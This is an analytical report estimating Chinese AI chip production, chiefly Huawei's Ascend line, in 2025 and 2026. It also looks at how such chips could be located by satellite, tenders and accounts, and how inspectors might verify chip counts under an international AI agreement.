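|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 500,000 | 430,000 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | 1,000,000, shared with the 950PR | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| 950PR | 680,000 left after the 950DT | About 4 million | 680,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 1,430,000 |

An analyst who compared 1.5 million sets of logic dies with enough HBM for 750,000 chips would estimate a total of 750,000 chips, about half the right answer. If the analyst instead added the 950PR's ordinary memory to the HBM supply, memory would never seem short, and the analyst could err in the opposite direction by counting all 1 million 950s as the faster 950DT.

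The table assigns the shared dies to the 950DT first because Huawei has more reason to use its scarce HBM than to leave it idle. The number of 950PRs then depends on SMIC's output, for which the range is very wide. Epoch AI's figure of 750,000 is a reported shipping plan that no supply limit confirms, so it is the least certain of the large figures.

Dies that lack memory one year can still be made into finished chips the next. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends in total. If they were right, Huawei entered 2026 with about a million spare dies, enough for roughly 500,000 910Cs before packaging losses. With a new supply of suitable HBM, Huawei could turn them into finished chips in about two months, instead of the eight months it takes when starting from a blank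 wafer.

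## Combining the estimates into one total

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress he thought Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). Three months later Patel and colleagues put the year's total at 805,000. Anyone adding up the chips missing from US export records has to choose between these figures or reconcile them.

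### Why the figures for 2025 disagree

Kessler was talking about capacity. Huawei could finish more chips than Chinese factories could make, because it had a large stock of TSMC dies. If BIS was assessing only what SMIC could add, 200,000 would be low but not absurd. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the number as 200,000 without saying it was an upper limit, so it reads as a forecast.

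Kessler may also have meant only the 910C, though this is a guess because BIS does not appear to have explained its figure. According to the Bloomberg story in Gulf News, Huawei had told customers that it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, with about 100,000 more reserved for its own cloud unit and possibly some state projects.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate 805,000 finished chips of all types, including 653,000 910Cs. They call the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 is mostly not independent of theirs. According to its notes on method, Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures for Huawei, and for the 910C it trusts SemiAnalysis most because its figures are the most detailed.

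Bloomberg's sources are more independent. They expected about 300,000 910Cs in 2025 and up to 1 million dies across the Ascend line. If the 910Cs took 600,000 dies, two each, and the other 400,000 went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have made about 700,000 chips. That is fairly close to Patel and colleagues' 805,000, but their mix contains many more 910Cs and would need nearly 1.5 million dies.

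Revenue is another way to check the number of finished chips. Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). That is about $9,400 per chip if Huawei sold 800,000, or $37,500 if it sold 200,000. The higher price is close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's B300, which is about seven times as fast as Huawei's newest chip. Customers are very unlikely to have paid that much for a 910C, so 200,000 is too low, and 700,000 to 800,000 seems about right.

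### The figures for 2026

By December 2025 the US government was using a very different number. Its decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China took account of estimates that Huawei's capacity for the 910C would reach "a few million" in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by the House Select Committee on China (2025) in a letter objecting to the decision. Each figure suited the policy it accompanied, since Kessler's had supported the argument that export controls were working and the new one supported the argument that Huawei was already a serious rival to Nvidia.

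"A few million" is believable as a count of logic dies, but it was far too high as a forecast of finished 910Cs. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, but only about 300,000 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM.

The 2026 plan reported by Bloomberg was for 1.6 million dies, which comes to only 700,000 chips, 600,000 of them 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.5 million chips. The difference is mainly 950PRs. Two unnamed insiders later said that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 of those in 2026, and adding them to Bloomberg's 700,000 gives about 1.45 million.

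| Year | Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At most 200,000 | Kessler | Capacity |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues | Chips shipped |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI | Chips produced |
| 2025 | Up to 1 million | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | Dies, including stock |
| 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | Dies, including stock |
| 2026 | "A few million" | Estimates behind the H200 decision | Capacity for the 910C |
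| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI | Chips produced |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | The Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | Chips Huawei expects to ship |

The last two rows agree, but half of Epoch AI's total is planned shipments of the 950PR, so both figures depend heavily on what Huawei hopes to do. Production and shipments could also differ noticeably in 2026. RTHK (2026) reported in March that mass production of the 950PR would begin in April and full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. Huawei planned to launch the 950DT in the fourth quarter. Chips finished in December may therefore reach customers in 2027, and an analyst who took production figures from one source and shipment figures from another could count them in both years.

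Huawei may deliver fewer than 1.5 million chips, because its revenue forecast looks low for that many. It expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders received by the spring. If 320,000 950DTs sell for $20,000 each, as Epoch AI assumes, they would bring in $6.4 billion. The other 1.18 million chips would then average about $4,700 each, roughly half the average price in 2025. However, later orders may have raised the revenue, and the forecast may not fully count chips supplied to Huawei's own cloud unit.

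### Counting the TSMC dies once

Adding TSMC's dies to the published chip figures would badly overstate the total, because it would count many chips twice. The House Select Committee's letter mentions "nearly three million chips" that TSMC made for a Huawei shell company, but these were dies, enough for at most about 1.45 million 910Cs. Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025, and many of them contained those dies.

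A stock account avoids this. The table below starts with 2.9 million TSMC dies and subtracts the number needed for each year's 910Bs and 910Cs. It assumes that 80% of packages survived assembly and that Huawei used TSMC's dies before SMIC's. The 950 isn't in the table because its dies have a different design and come from SMIC.

| Millions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 910Bs and 910Cs | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
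| TSMC dies available | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Dies used, with packaging losses | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| TSMC dies left at the end of the year | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dies needed from SMIC | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Only the top row should go into a total of chips. The other rows show where the dies came from.

On these numbers, TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. That fits the teardowns, which kept finding TSMC dies, and Patel and colleagues' expectation in September 2025 that the stock would run out within nine months. SMIC also supplied some dies in both years, and each one that Huawei used left a TSMC die for later. The estimate could therefore be quite wrong about which foundry made a given year's chips, but the number of chips would still be right because memory limited how many Huawei could finish.

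The account also suggests that Huawei may have more spare logic dies than the earlier estimate of about a million, which left out the TSMC stock. If SMIC made the 2.5 million dies that Patel and colleagues expected, and Huawei mostly used TSMC's, close to 3 million dies were unused at the start of 2026. Their forecast for SMIC may have been too high, but with a large delivery of suitable HBM, Huawei could make several hundred thousand chips from even half that many dies.

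Huawei has published one figure that helps to check the stock of finished chips. In September 2026 it said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 910C "supernodes", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a group of chips connected by very fast links, and the standard 910C version has 384 chips. A thousand of these would hold 384,000 chips, or around 40% of the 910Cs that Huawei had probably made by then. If the supernodes are all full-sized, this gives a minimum for the number of finished 910Cs, but the total could still be 700,000 or a million.

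### Converting to H100-equivalents

To add up unlike chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each model to H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

An Ascend 950 is equivalent to about 0.5 H100s. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate uses an 8-bit format that the 910C does not support natively, so Epoch AI compares the 910C with the H100 at 16 bits and gets about 0.8.

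| Model | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.5 | 160,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | | 879,000 |

This matches Epoch AI's published figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, mostly from its much faster Blackwell Ultra and Rubin lines, come to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power.

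Converting chips to H100-equivalents also makes Huawei's growth look smaller. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. The number of chips nearly doubles in 2026, but their total computing power rises by only about two-thirds because the 950 is weaker than the 910C.

#### What the unit hides

H100-equivalents leave out memory bandwidth, where Huawei does somewhat better. The 950PR has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, the 950DT has 4 and the 910C has 3.2, so Huawei's 2026 chips together have as much bandwidth as about 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply about 21 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's share by this measure at a little over 5%. The difference matters for running chatbots and agents, because memory bandwidth often limits their speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run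 AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Huawei is at a disadvantage in software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Software makes a large difference to a system's output. In one test that Epoch AI cites, changing only the program that ran the model raised the output of an Nvidia system nearly fivefold. The gap may be narrowing. RTHK's sources said Chinese technology companies were happier with the 950PR because it works better with software written for Nvidia chips.

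A chip also counts the same in this unit whether it runs alone or in a cluster of thousands. Huawei compensates for its weak chips mainly by connecting very large numbers of them. The supernode it announced in September links 4,096 Ascend 960s and can perform 8 million trillion 8-bit operations per second, about as many as 4,000 H100s. Whether it performs like 4,000 H100s depends on the job, because chips that are far apart share links that can become congested. Jobs that mostly move data between neighbouring chips should run well, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of the whole system's performance.

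To judge whether someone could carry out a large training run, it seems best to treat the H100-equivalent total as an upper limit on what Huawei's chips can do today. The chips will probably get closer to that limit as their software improves.

### The other Chinese designers

Chips from Chinese companies other than Huawei are also missing from US licence records. Cambricon's are the easiest of these to count because it has to publish accounts for its shareholders. Its annual report lists 127,673 chips produced and 117,436 sold in 2025, but these figures include small chips for devices outside data centres.

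Epoch AI estimates the number of small chips from their revenue and subtracts it from Cambricon's total. These chips brought in about 3.4 million yuan in 2025, which implies about 7,200 chips at their 2024 price of roughly 471 yuan each. That leaves about 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. At about 0.26 H100-equivalents each, they total roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, about one-twentieth of the computing power Huawei added. Even if Cambricon reached its reported target of 500,000 chips in 2026 and all of them matched the 590, it would add only 130,000 H100-equivalents.

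The evidence on the other designers is much thinner, and Epoch AI doesn't include them in its sales database.

| Designer | Output | Foundry now | Earlier foundry abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | About 110,000 AI chips in 2025 (Epoch AI) | SMIC | TSMC |
| Alibaba's T-Head | No firm count | SMIC | TSMC |
| Baidu's Kunlun | No firm count | SMIC | Samsung |
| Moore Threads | No firm count | SMIC | TSMC, reportedly |
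| MetaX | No firm count | SMIC | TSMC, reportedly |
| Biren | No firm count | SMIC | TSMC |
| Hygon | No firm count | Unclear | Unclear |

All the SMIC entries come from TrendForce. The last column matters because a chip one of these companies sells today could contain a die it bought abroad years ago and kept in stock. Only a teardown or the foundry's books would show where the die was made, and an analyst who assumed SMIC made all of these companies' dies would overestimate Chinese production.

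Public information about the chips suggests modest performance. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* describes Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E, released in January 2026, as largely comparable to Nvidia's H20, but with less than a quarter of the H20's memory bandwidth. An H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100-equivalents. Baidu planned to launch its M100 in 2026 and its M300 in 2027.

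Without counts for each company, an analyst can estimate the other Chinese designers' output from Huawei's share. Epoch AI puts that share at 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, the others make about 220,000. A much larger figure is unlikely because Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity so that Huawei's orders came first, according to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited by the House Select Committee.

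### A range for 2026

The low case in the next table assumes that the 950PR's late start cuts its output to 400,000, that Huawei can make only 150,000 950DTs from Chinese HBM, and that it used no smuggled memory. The high case assumes that SMIC makes 1 million 950PRs and that Huawei reaches Bloomberg's figure of 600,000 910Cs, which would require Huawei to have obtained about 90% of the foreign HBM stockpile. The high case keeps the 950DT at Epoch AI's estimate because autumn news about Chinese HBM was disappointing.

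| 2026 | Low | Epoch AI's mix | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 400,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 950DT | 150,000 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| 910C | 280,000 | 430,000 | 600,000 |
| Huawei, in H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 880,000 | 1,140,000 |
| Other designers' share | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| All Chinese designers, in H100-equivalents | 550,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,520,000 |

Chinese designers probably add about 0.6 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026 that do not appear in US licence files. This excludes smuggled Nvidia chips. The best single figure is perhaps 1 million, a little below the middle column, because the 950DT started late. These figures are judgements, not a statistical confidence interval, but the true total would fall outside the range only if several errors ran in the same direction.

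The 950PR adds the most uncertainty to the total. Its low and high cases differ by 300,000 H100-equivalents, and memory shortages do not narrow that gap. The 910C adds about 260,000 to the uncertainty, mostly because nobody outside the industry knows how much foreign HBM Huawei had left. The other designers' share adds about 200,000, and the 950DT adds 85,000.

Almost every number depends on SemiAnalysis's estimates of memory and shipments, because Epoch AI built on them. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about Huawei's share of the memory, for instance, published figures that seem to confirm one another would all be wrong.

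### How the share could change by 2028 and 2030

#### The case that it stays small

Much of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory that it can't easily replace. The 240,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese HBM are equivalent to only about 120,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects that part of the output to grow to about 1 million a year by 2028, only slightly more than Huawei's total output in 2026.

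Nvidia's output could approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Huawei's grows about 1.7-fold in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it makes with Google, more than twice what Huawei is likely to produce in the whole year.

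Huawei's Ascend 960 chips may hardly raise the computing power it gets from each wafer. The announced supernode implies that each 960 is worth about one H100-equivalent, twice as much as a 950, but most of that gain has to come from more silicon in each package. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

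The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that Huawei would remain well behind even under very optimistic assumptions of 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027.

#### The case that it grows

Epoch AI's 1% estimate for 2028 covers only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, so it is too low for China as a whole. It assumes that Huawei will get 65% of CXMT's HBM that year, plus all of XMC's. If other Chinese designers turn the rest of CXMT's HBM into computing power as efficiently as Huawei, they would add about 0.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate. A further 750,000 chips like the 950PR, with ordinary memory, would add about 0.4 million. The total would be close to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2% of Nvidia's output.

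Huawei could make more chips than that with ordinary memory, because SMIC's capacity would again be the limit. If SMIC gave a third of 60,000 advanced wafers a month to such chips and half the dies worked, it could make 8.6 million of them before packaging losses. They would amount to about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, or just over 4% of Nvidia's output in 2028. That would be a large change, but it would leave SMIC with much less capacity for phone chips.

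Huge-scale HBM smuggling could have a larger effect. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted in 2026, it would cost over $400 billion.

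The prospects are better for 2030. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Chinese companies start 2 million wafers of DRAM a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. If Nvidia doubled its output from 2028 to 2030, Huawei's output would be 6% to 9% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls the calculation very rough, and another forecast puts China's DRAM capacity at only 1.4 million wafers a month.

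The small case looks more likely for 2028, because companies would already have to be building much of the equipment needed for a larger one. After that, the outcome depends mostly on how quickly CXMT learns to make HBM, and a forecast for 2030 could easily be several times too high or too low.

China's stock of AI chips can grow even as its share of new computing power falls, and the stock matters more for enforcing a limit on training. Huawei's chips from 2024 to 2026 come to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and chips from the other designers bring the total to around 2 million. If yearly additions rise to 2 million by 2028, the stock will pass 5 million by the end of that year, even with China's share at less than half its 2026 level.

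## Locating the chips and counting them at the source

Huawei's chips from 2024 to 2026 come to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's satellite analysis has located only about 200,000 of them, at two data centre campuses in Inner Mongolia. There is much less public evidence about the rest. Tenders, company accounts and customs data can help analysts identify who bought them and sometimes where they are. An accurate count would have to start in the factories, which would require China's cooperation.

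### Tenders, announcements and accounts

Chinese state companies publish tenders when they buy servers. In 2024 the carrier China Mobile sought about 8,000 AI training servers, and companies that build servers around Huawei's chips won the order. At eight chips per server, that would be about 64,000 Ascends. A tender is good evidence of who is buying, but the buyer may take delivery over several years and spread the servers over many sites. Private companies don't have to publish tenders, and some buy a lot of chips. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) names Alibaba and ByteDance among the buyers of the Ascend 950PR.

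Announcements and leaks are more likely to name a site, but they often describe plans. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents, at a data centre it is building. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, and the site, in Ulanqab, may not begin partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028. Huawei may not have made the chips yet. The cluster would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and slightly more than the whole year's output in Epoch's low case.

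Company accounts are better evidence of how many chips a designer sold than of where they went. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the sales of nine Chinese designers besides Huawei, relying largely on company reports. The largest estimates are 470,000 chips for Alibaba's T-Head and 200,000 for Baidu's Kunlunxin. The nine designers' combined total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, against 700,000 for Huawei, which gives Huawei a 77% share, close to Epoch AI's 80%. But ChinaTalk had to take its Huawei figures from Epoch AI, because Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange and doesn't publish Ascend sales. ChinaTalk's range for all Chinese-designed chips is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

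The Chinese government also publishes a national total for AI computing capacity, which CGTN (2026) put at 1.88 million petaflops at the end of March 2026. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The total equals about 1.9 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations, or about half as many if they count 8-bit operations. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China, including legally bought and smuggled Nvidia chips, add up to about 1.8 million, so the 16-bit reading seems more likely. The national total covers every brand of chip, so it can't show how many are Ascends.

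### Satellite images and power

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment shows roughly how much power it can use. The method has three steps:

1. Find large halls with cooling equipment and backup generators beside them or on the roof.
2. Estimate the cooling capacity and, from that, the IT power, meaning the power that reaches the computers.
3. Decide which chips are inside and work out how many that power could run.

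The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that analysts can recognise the main features of a data centre in satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. A large building with nothing but truck bays around it is probably a warehouse.

#### The Horinger campus

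Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, from land clearing in October 2023. By June 2025 the first AI building was structurally complete and its cooling fans were turning. Many satellites record each colour a moment apart, so a moving fan leaves coloured streaks in the images. Epoch AI also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside, and it did not count one building as fully operational while a crane stood over it. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with about 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

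Around 23 September 2026, a fourth building on the campus passed its "completion acceptance filing", according to a local government announcement. Epoch AI allows three months from then for Huawei to install the servers, so it expects the campus to reach 216 megawatts and 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December.

These figures depend on how full the buildings are. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the campus's capacity for AI at up to 286 megawatts. Epoch AI counts only about 76% of such capacity, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. If Huawei fills its own racks completely, the true figure could be about a third higher than this adjusted estimate.

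The estimate also does not give a firm number of chips. Epoch AI thinks the campus uses both 910Bs and 910Cs, and 81,000 H100-equivalents would be about 100,000 chips if all were 910Cs or 240,000 if all were 910Bs.

#### Mistaking one chip for another

The other campus is in Ulanqab and belongs to the data centre company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists it at 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100-equivalents, all from 910Cs, but the evidence is weaker than for Horinger. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the chips' owner only speculatively, and it generally assumes that a building starts operating three months after construction ends. If ByteDance was waiting for chips, some of the buildings could have stood empty for much longer.

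Estimates of a site's computing power depend heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* covers a site with 169 megawatts of IT power, almost the same as Horinger. It lists only 32,000 H100-equivalents there, because Epoch AI thinks the chips are Nvidia H20s. An analyst who took them for Ascends would add about 80,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips that aren't there. The mistake is easy to make in China, where foreign chips provide about half of the computing power, according to ChinaTalk's figures.

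In 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists disagrees in part, because images can confirm construction and give a broad idea of capacity. Both positions seem right for Horinger. The images there were good evidence of power and dates, but Epoch AI needed other sources to identify the chips.

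Coverage of Chinese data centres is also poor. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of those sites are Chinese and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. The city of Ulanqab alone had attracted 84 data centre projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a windswept city in north China became an AI powerhouse* (2026).

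#### Whether large linked systems are easier to find

Huawei's current 384-chip supernode would fit on one floor of an ordinary building, so it may not be much easier to find than scattered servers. It fills only 16 racks and uses a little over half a megawatt, based on the power per chip that Epoch AI's figures for VNET imply.

The next system, which Epoch AI expected to ship in the fourth quarter of 2026, links 8,192 chips in 128 racks of 64. It would need about 15 megawatts, still well below the 50 to 100 megawatts at which the Federation of American Scientists considers data centres easiest to identify. Smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings and have no clear signature from above.

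Linked systems are easier to trace on the ground because each one needs a lot of optical equipment and specialist installation, so more companies know about it. A standard 910C supernode has 384 chips, so an analyst who sees a tender for ten knows the order is for 3,840 chips. Satellites become useful once an owner puts many systems together. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei will soon be able to link as many as 100,000 chips, which would need about 180 megawatts.

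### Ascends outside China

There is almost no public evidence that Ascend chips have been delivered abroad. The clearest case is a Malaysian cloud service that uses eight of them, though Huawei said it had not sold any in Malaysia.

Customs data could not have confirmed even that case. China publishes the value of its exports by product code and destination, but a server with Ascend chips can fall under the same code as many other computers. Eight chips at $20,000 each would be worth $160,000, while China exports roughly $200 billion of computers and parts a year. An order the size of the Malaysian government's $494 million project might show up as a jump in one month's exports to one country, but so might a delivery of ordinary servers. Exporters can also lie about what is in a shipment. Stan describes how smugglers use decoy processors to bring HBM into China, partly through Hong Kong.

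Most of the other reports concern plans:

| Market | What Huawei reportedly planned | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A launch in the fourth quarter of 2026 | None public |
| Latin America | Possible use in its own cloud services, with no date | None public |
| Egypt | Exploring the market | None public |

*Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, July 2026) describes the South Korean plan. The head of Huawei Cloud in Latin America told Patrick in June that the Ascend 950 was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China. The Straits Times mentions Egypt.

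These plans now look doubtful. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put its worldwide launch on hold. Huawei had also recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times, so it has little reason to look for more customers abroad.

Foreign customers can use Ascend chips without importing them. Since 30 November 2026, Huawei Cloud has rented Ascend 950 clusters to customers overseas, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A company in Brazil could run its model on chips in Inner Mongolia, so foreign use doesn't show that hardware was exported.

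### Counting chips where companies make them

Thousands of buildings in China could hold Ascend chips, but only a few factories can make the dies and the HBM. Published proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore focus heavily on production.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chain of custody in which companies document every transfer and storage of chip components. It combines this with fab inspections that use cameras, employee interviews and stock audits. Inspectors would check that a fab has the capacity its owner declared and isn't making or distributing chips without authorisation.

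*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, covers how the chips are used. It provides for continuous checks at declared clusters, including on-site inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the owner described it truthfully. If these checks didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

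Applied to Ascends, the measures would ask different things of China:

| Measure | What China would have to allow | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations by chip designers | Huawei reports output and stock by model | Anything Huawei leaves out |
| Inspectors and cameras at fabs | Foreigners see how many wafers SMIC starts and how many dies work | Output of an undeclared fab |
| Checks at memory plants | CXMT and others report HBM output and customers | Smuggled HBM, and chips that use ordinary memory |
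| Serial numbers read at packaging | Inspectors record every finished chip | Chips from an undeclared packaging plant |
| Inspections at data centres | Foreigners enter commercial and state sites | Chips at undeclared sites |

#### Matching wafers to chips

The measures are much stronger together, because inspectors can compare what enters each plant with what leaves it. For logic dies, the comparison is:

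missing dies = opening stock + dies made − dies in finished chips − rejected dies − closing stock

Inspectors can easily check the number of dies made by multiplying the number of wafers by the dies on each. They can also read the serial numbers on finished chips at packaging and again at the data centre. A working chip with no number on the list would be strong evidence of undeclared production.

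Rejected dies are the hardest part of the count. Under the earlier assumptions, SMIC needs about 40,000 wafers to make the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. Those wafers hold 5.7 million dies, half of which work. If SMIC reported a yield of 47.5% instead of 50%, about 143,000 good dies would go unrecorded, enough for roughly 54,000 chips. Nobody outside SMIC knows its yield to within 2.5 percentage points. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects, test a sample to check that they are faulty, and watch SMIC destroy them. They would have to do the same for packages that fail assembly.

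SMIC would object, with some reason, that its yields are among its most valuable secrets. Inspectors could partly address this concern by recording only the size and number of dies on each wafer, without looking at the circuits. They would still have to distinguish AI dies from the phone processors that SMIC makes on similar lines.

Memory is a useful second check for the 950DT, but less so if Huawei's customers supply their own HBM, because that memory would not appear in the records of a monitored Chinese plant. The 950PR's memory is even harder to track. If it is close to ordinary DRAM, 75,000 of these chips would need only about 0.2% of CXMT's annual wafer capacity.

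Undeclared plants are the other weakness. Satellites can probably find a large fab, because it needs a big building, lots of power and constant deliveries, but they can't show whether it makes 7-nanometre AI dies or cheap chips for cars. Inspectors would need the right to visit sites that China had not declared, including those in the network that Huawei allegedly controls.

#### Chips from before the monitoring

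Inspectors arriving at SMIC tomorrow could learn very little there about the chips already in use. By the end of 2026, Chinese designers will have made around 2 million H100-equivalents. A 5% error in that starting figure would be 100,000, more than the Horinger campus holds today.

China could declare its existing stock of chips and open its factory logs, test records and delivery notes to inspectors. They could then compare these with the chips they find, and with TSMC's records for the diverted dies. However, old records are easier to falsify than new ones, and some chips have failed or changed hands. An agreement could require owners to hand over failed chips, since otherwise they could claim that a missing chip had broken.

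Inspectors would also need to count the unused dies, of which Huawei may have had close to 3 million at the start of 2026.

### Hiding 5% of a year's output

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit every training run to 10²⁵ operations, and China declares only 95% of Huawei's 2026 output. On Epoch AI's figures, the undeclared 5% would be 75,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. The low and high cases for 2026 give about 25,000 and 57,000 H100-equivalents.

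The hidden chips would make a cluster about half as powerful as the Horinger campus. At 16 bits, 44,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A training run at 30% of that speed would pass the limit in nine days. TechNode reports that Huawei designed its cloud platform to sustain training for 40 days. A run of that length would reach about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the limit. This assumes the software works well on so many Ascends, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 gives some reason to doubt that it would.

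#### What outside evidence would show

Production estimates are far too imprecise to reveal the missing 44,000 H100-equivalents. Those for Huawei's 2026 output range from 500,000 to 1.14 million.

The chips would be easier to find by satellite if they were all in one place. Together they would need between 80 and 130 megawatts, depending on the mix of models. A new building of that size would be visible, and if the agreement required China to declare every large data centre, inspectors could ask to see any that was missing from the list. Inspectors looking in Ulanqab would first have to rule out dozens of other projects.

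China could avoid the new building by using existing ones. Horinger's full capacity is about 70 megawatts above Epoch AI's projection for December, so racks that analysts assume are empty could hold more than half of the hidden chips. Or China could divide the chips among ten existing buildings, each using about 10 megawatts. Training across ten sites would be slower, because links between cities carry much less data than those inside a supernode, but a state that wanted to break the limit might accept the delay.

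#### What inspectors would find

If all 75,000 chips were 950s, SMIC would need about 2,800 wafers to make them, or only 0.4% of a year's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month. Fabs move wafers in sealed pods of 25, so inspectors in the fabs would be looking for about 112 pods. They would probably miss these on occasional visits. With continuous cameras and a full count of rejected dies, they would have a good chance of finding them, if SMIC made the dies at a monitored plant.

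The count would fail if the hidden chips were 910Cs made from old dies. If a quarter of packages failed, making 75,000 working 910Cs would take 200,000 dies, less than a tenth of the stock Huawei may have had at the start of the year. Each chip would also be more powerful than the average Ascend, and together they would provide about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

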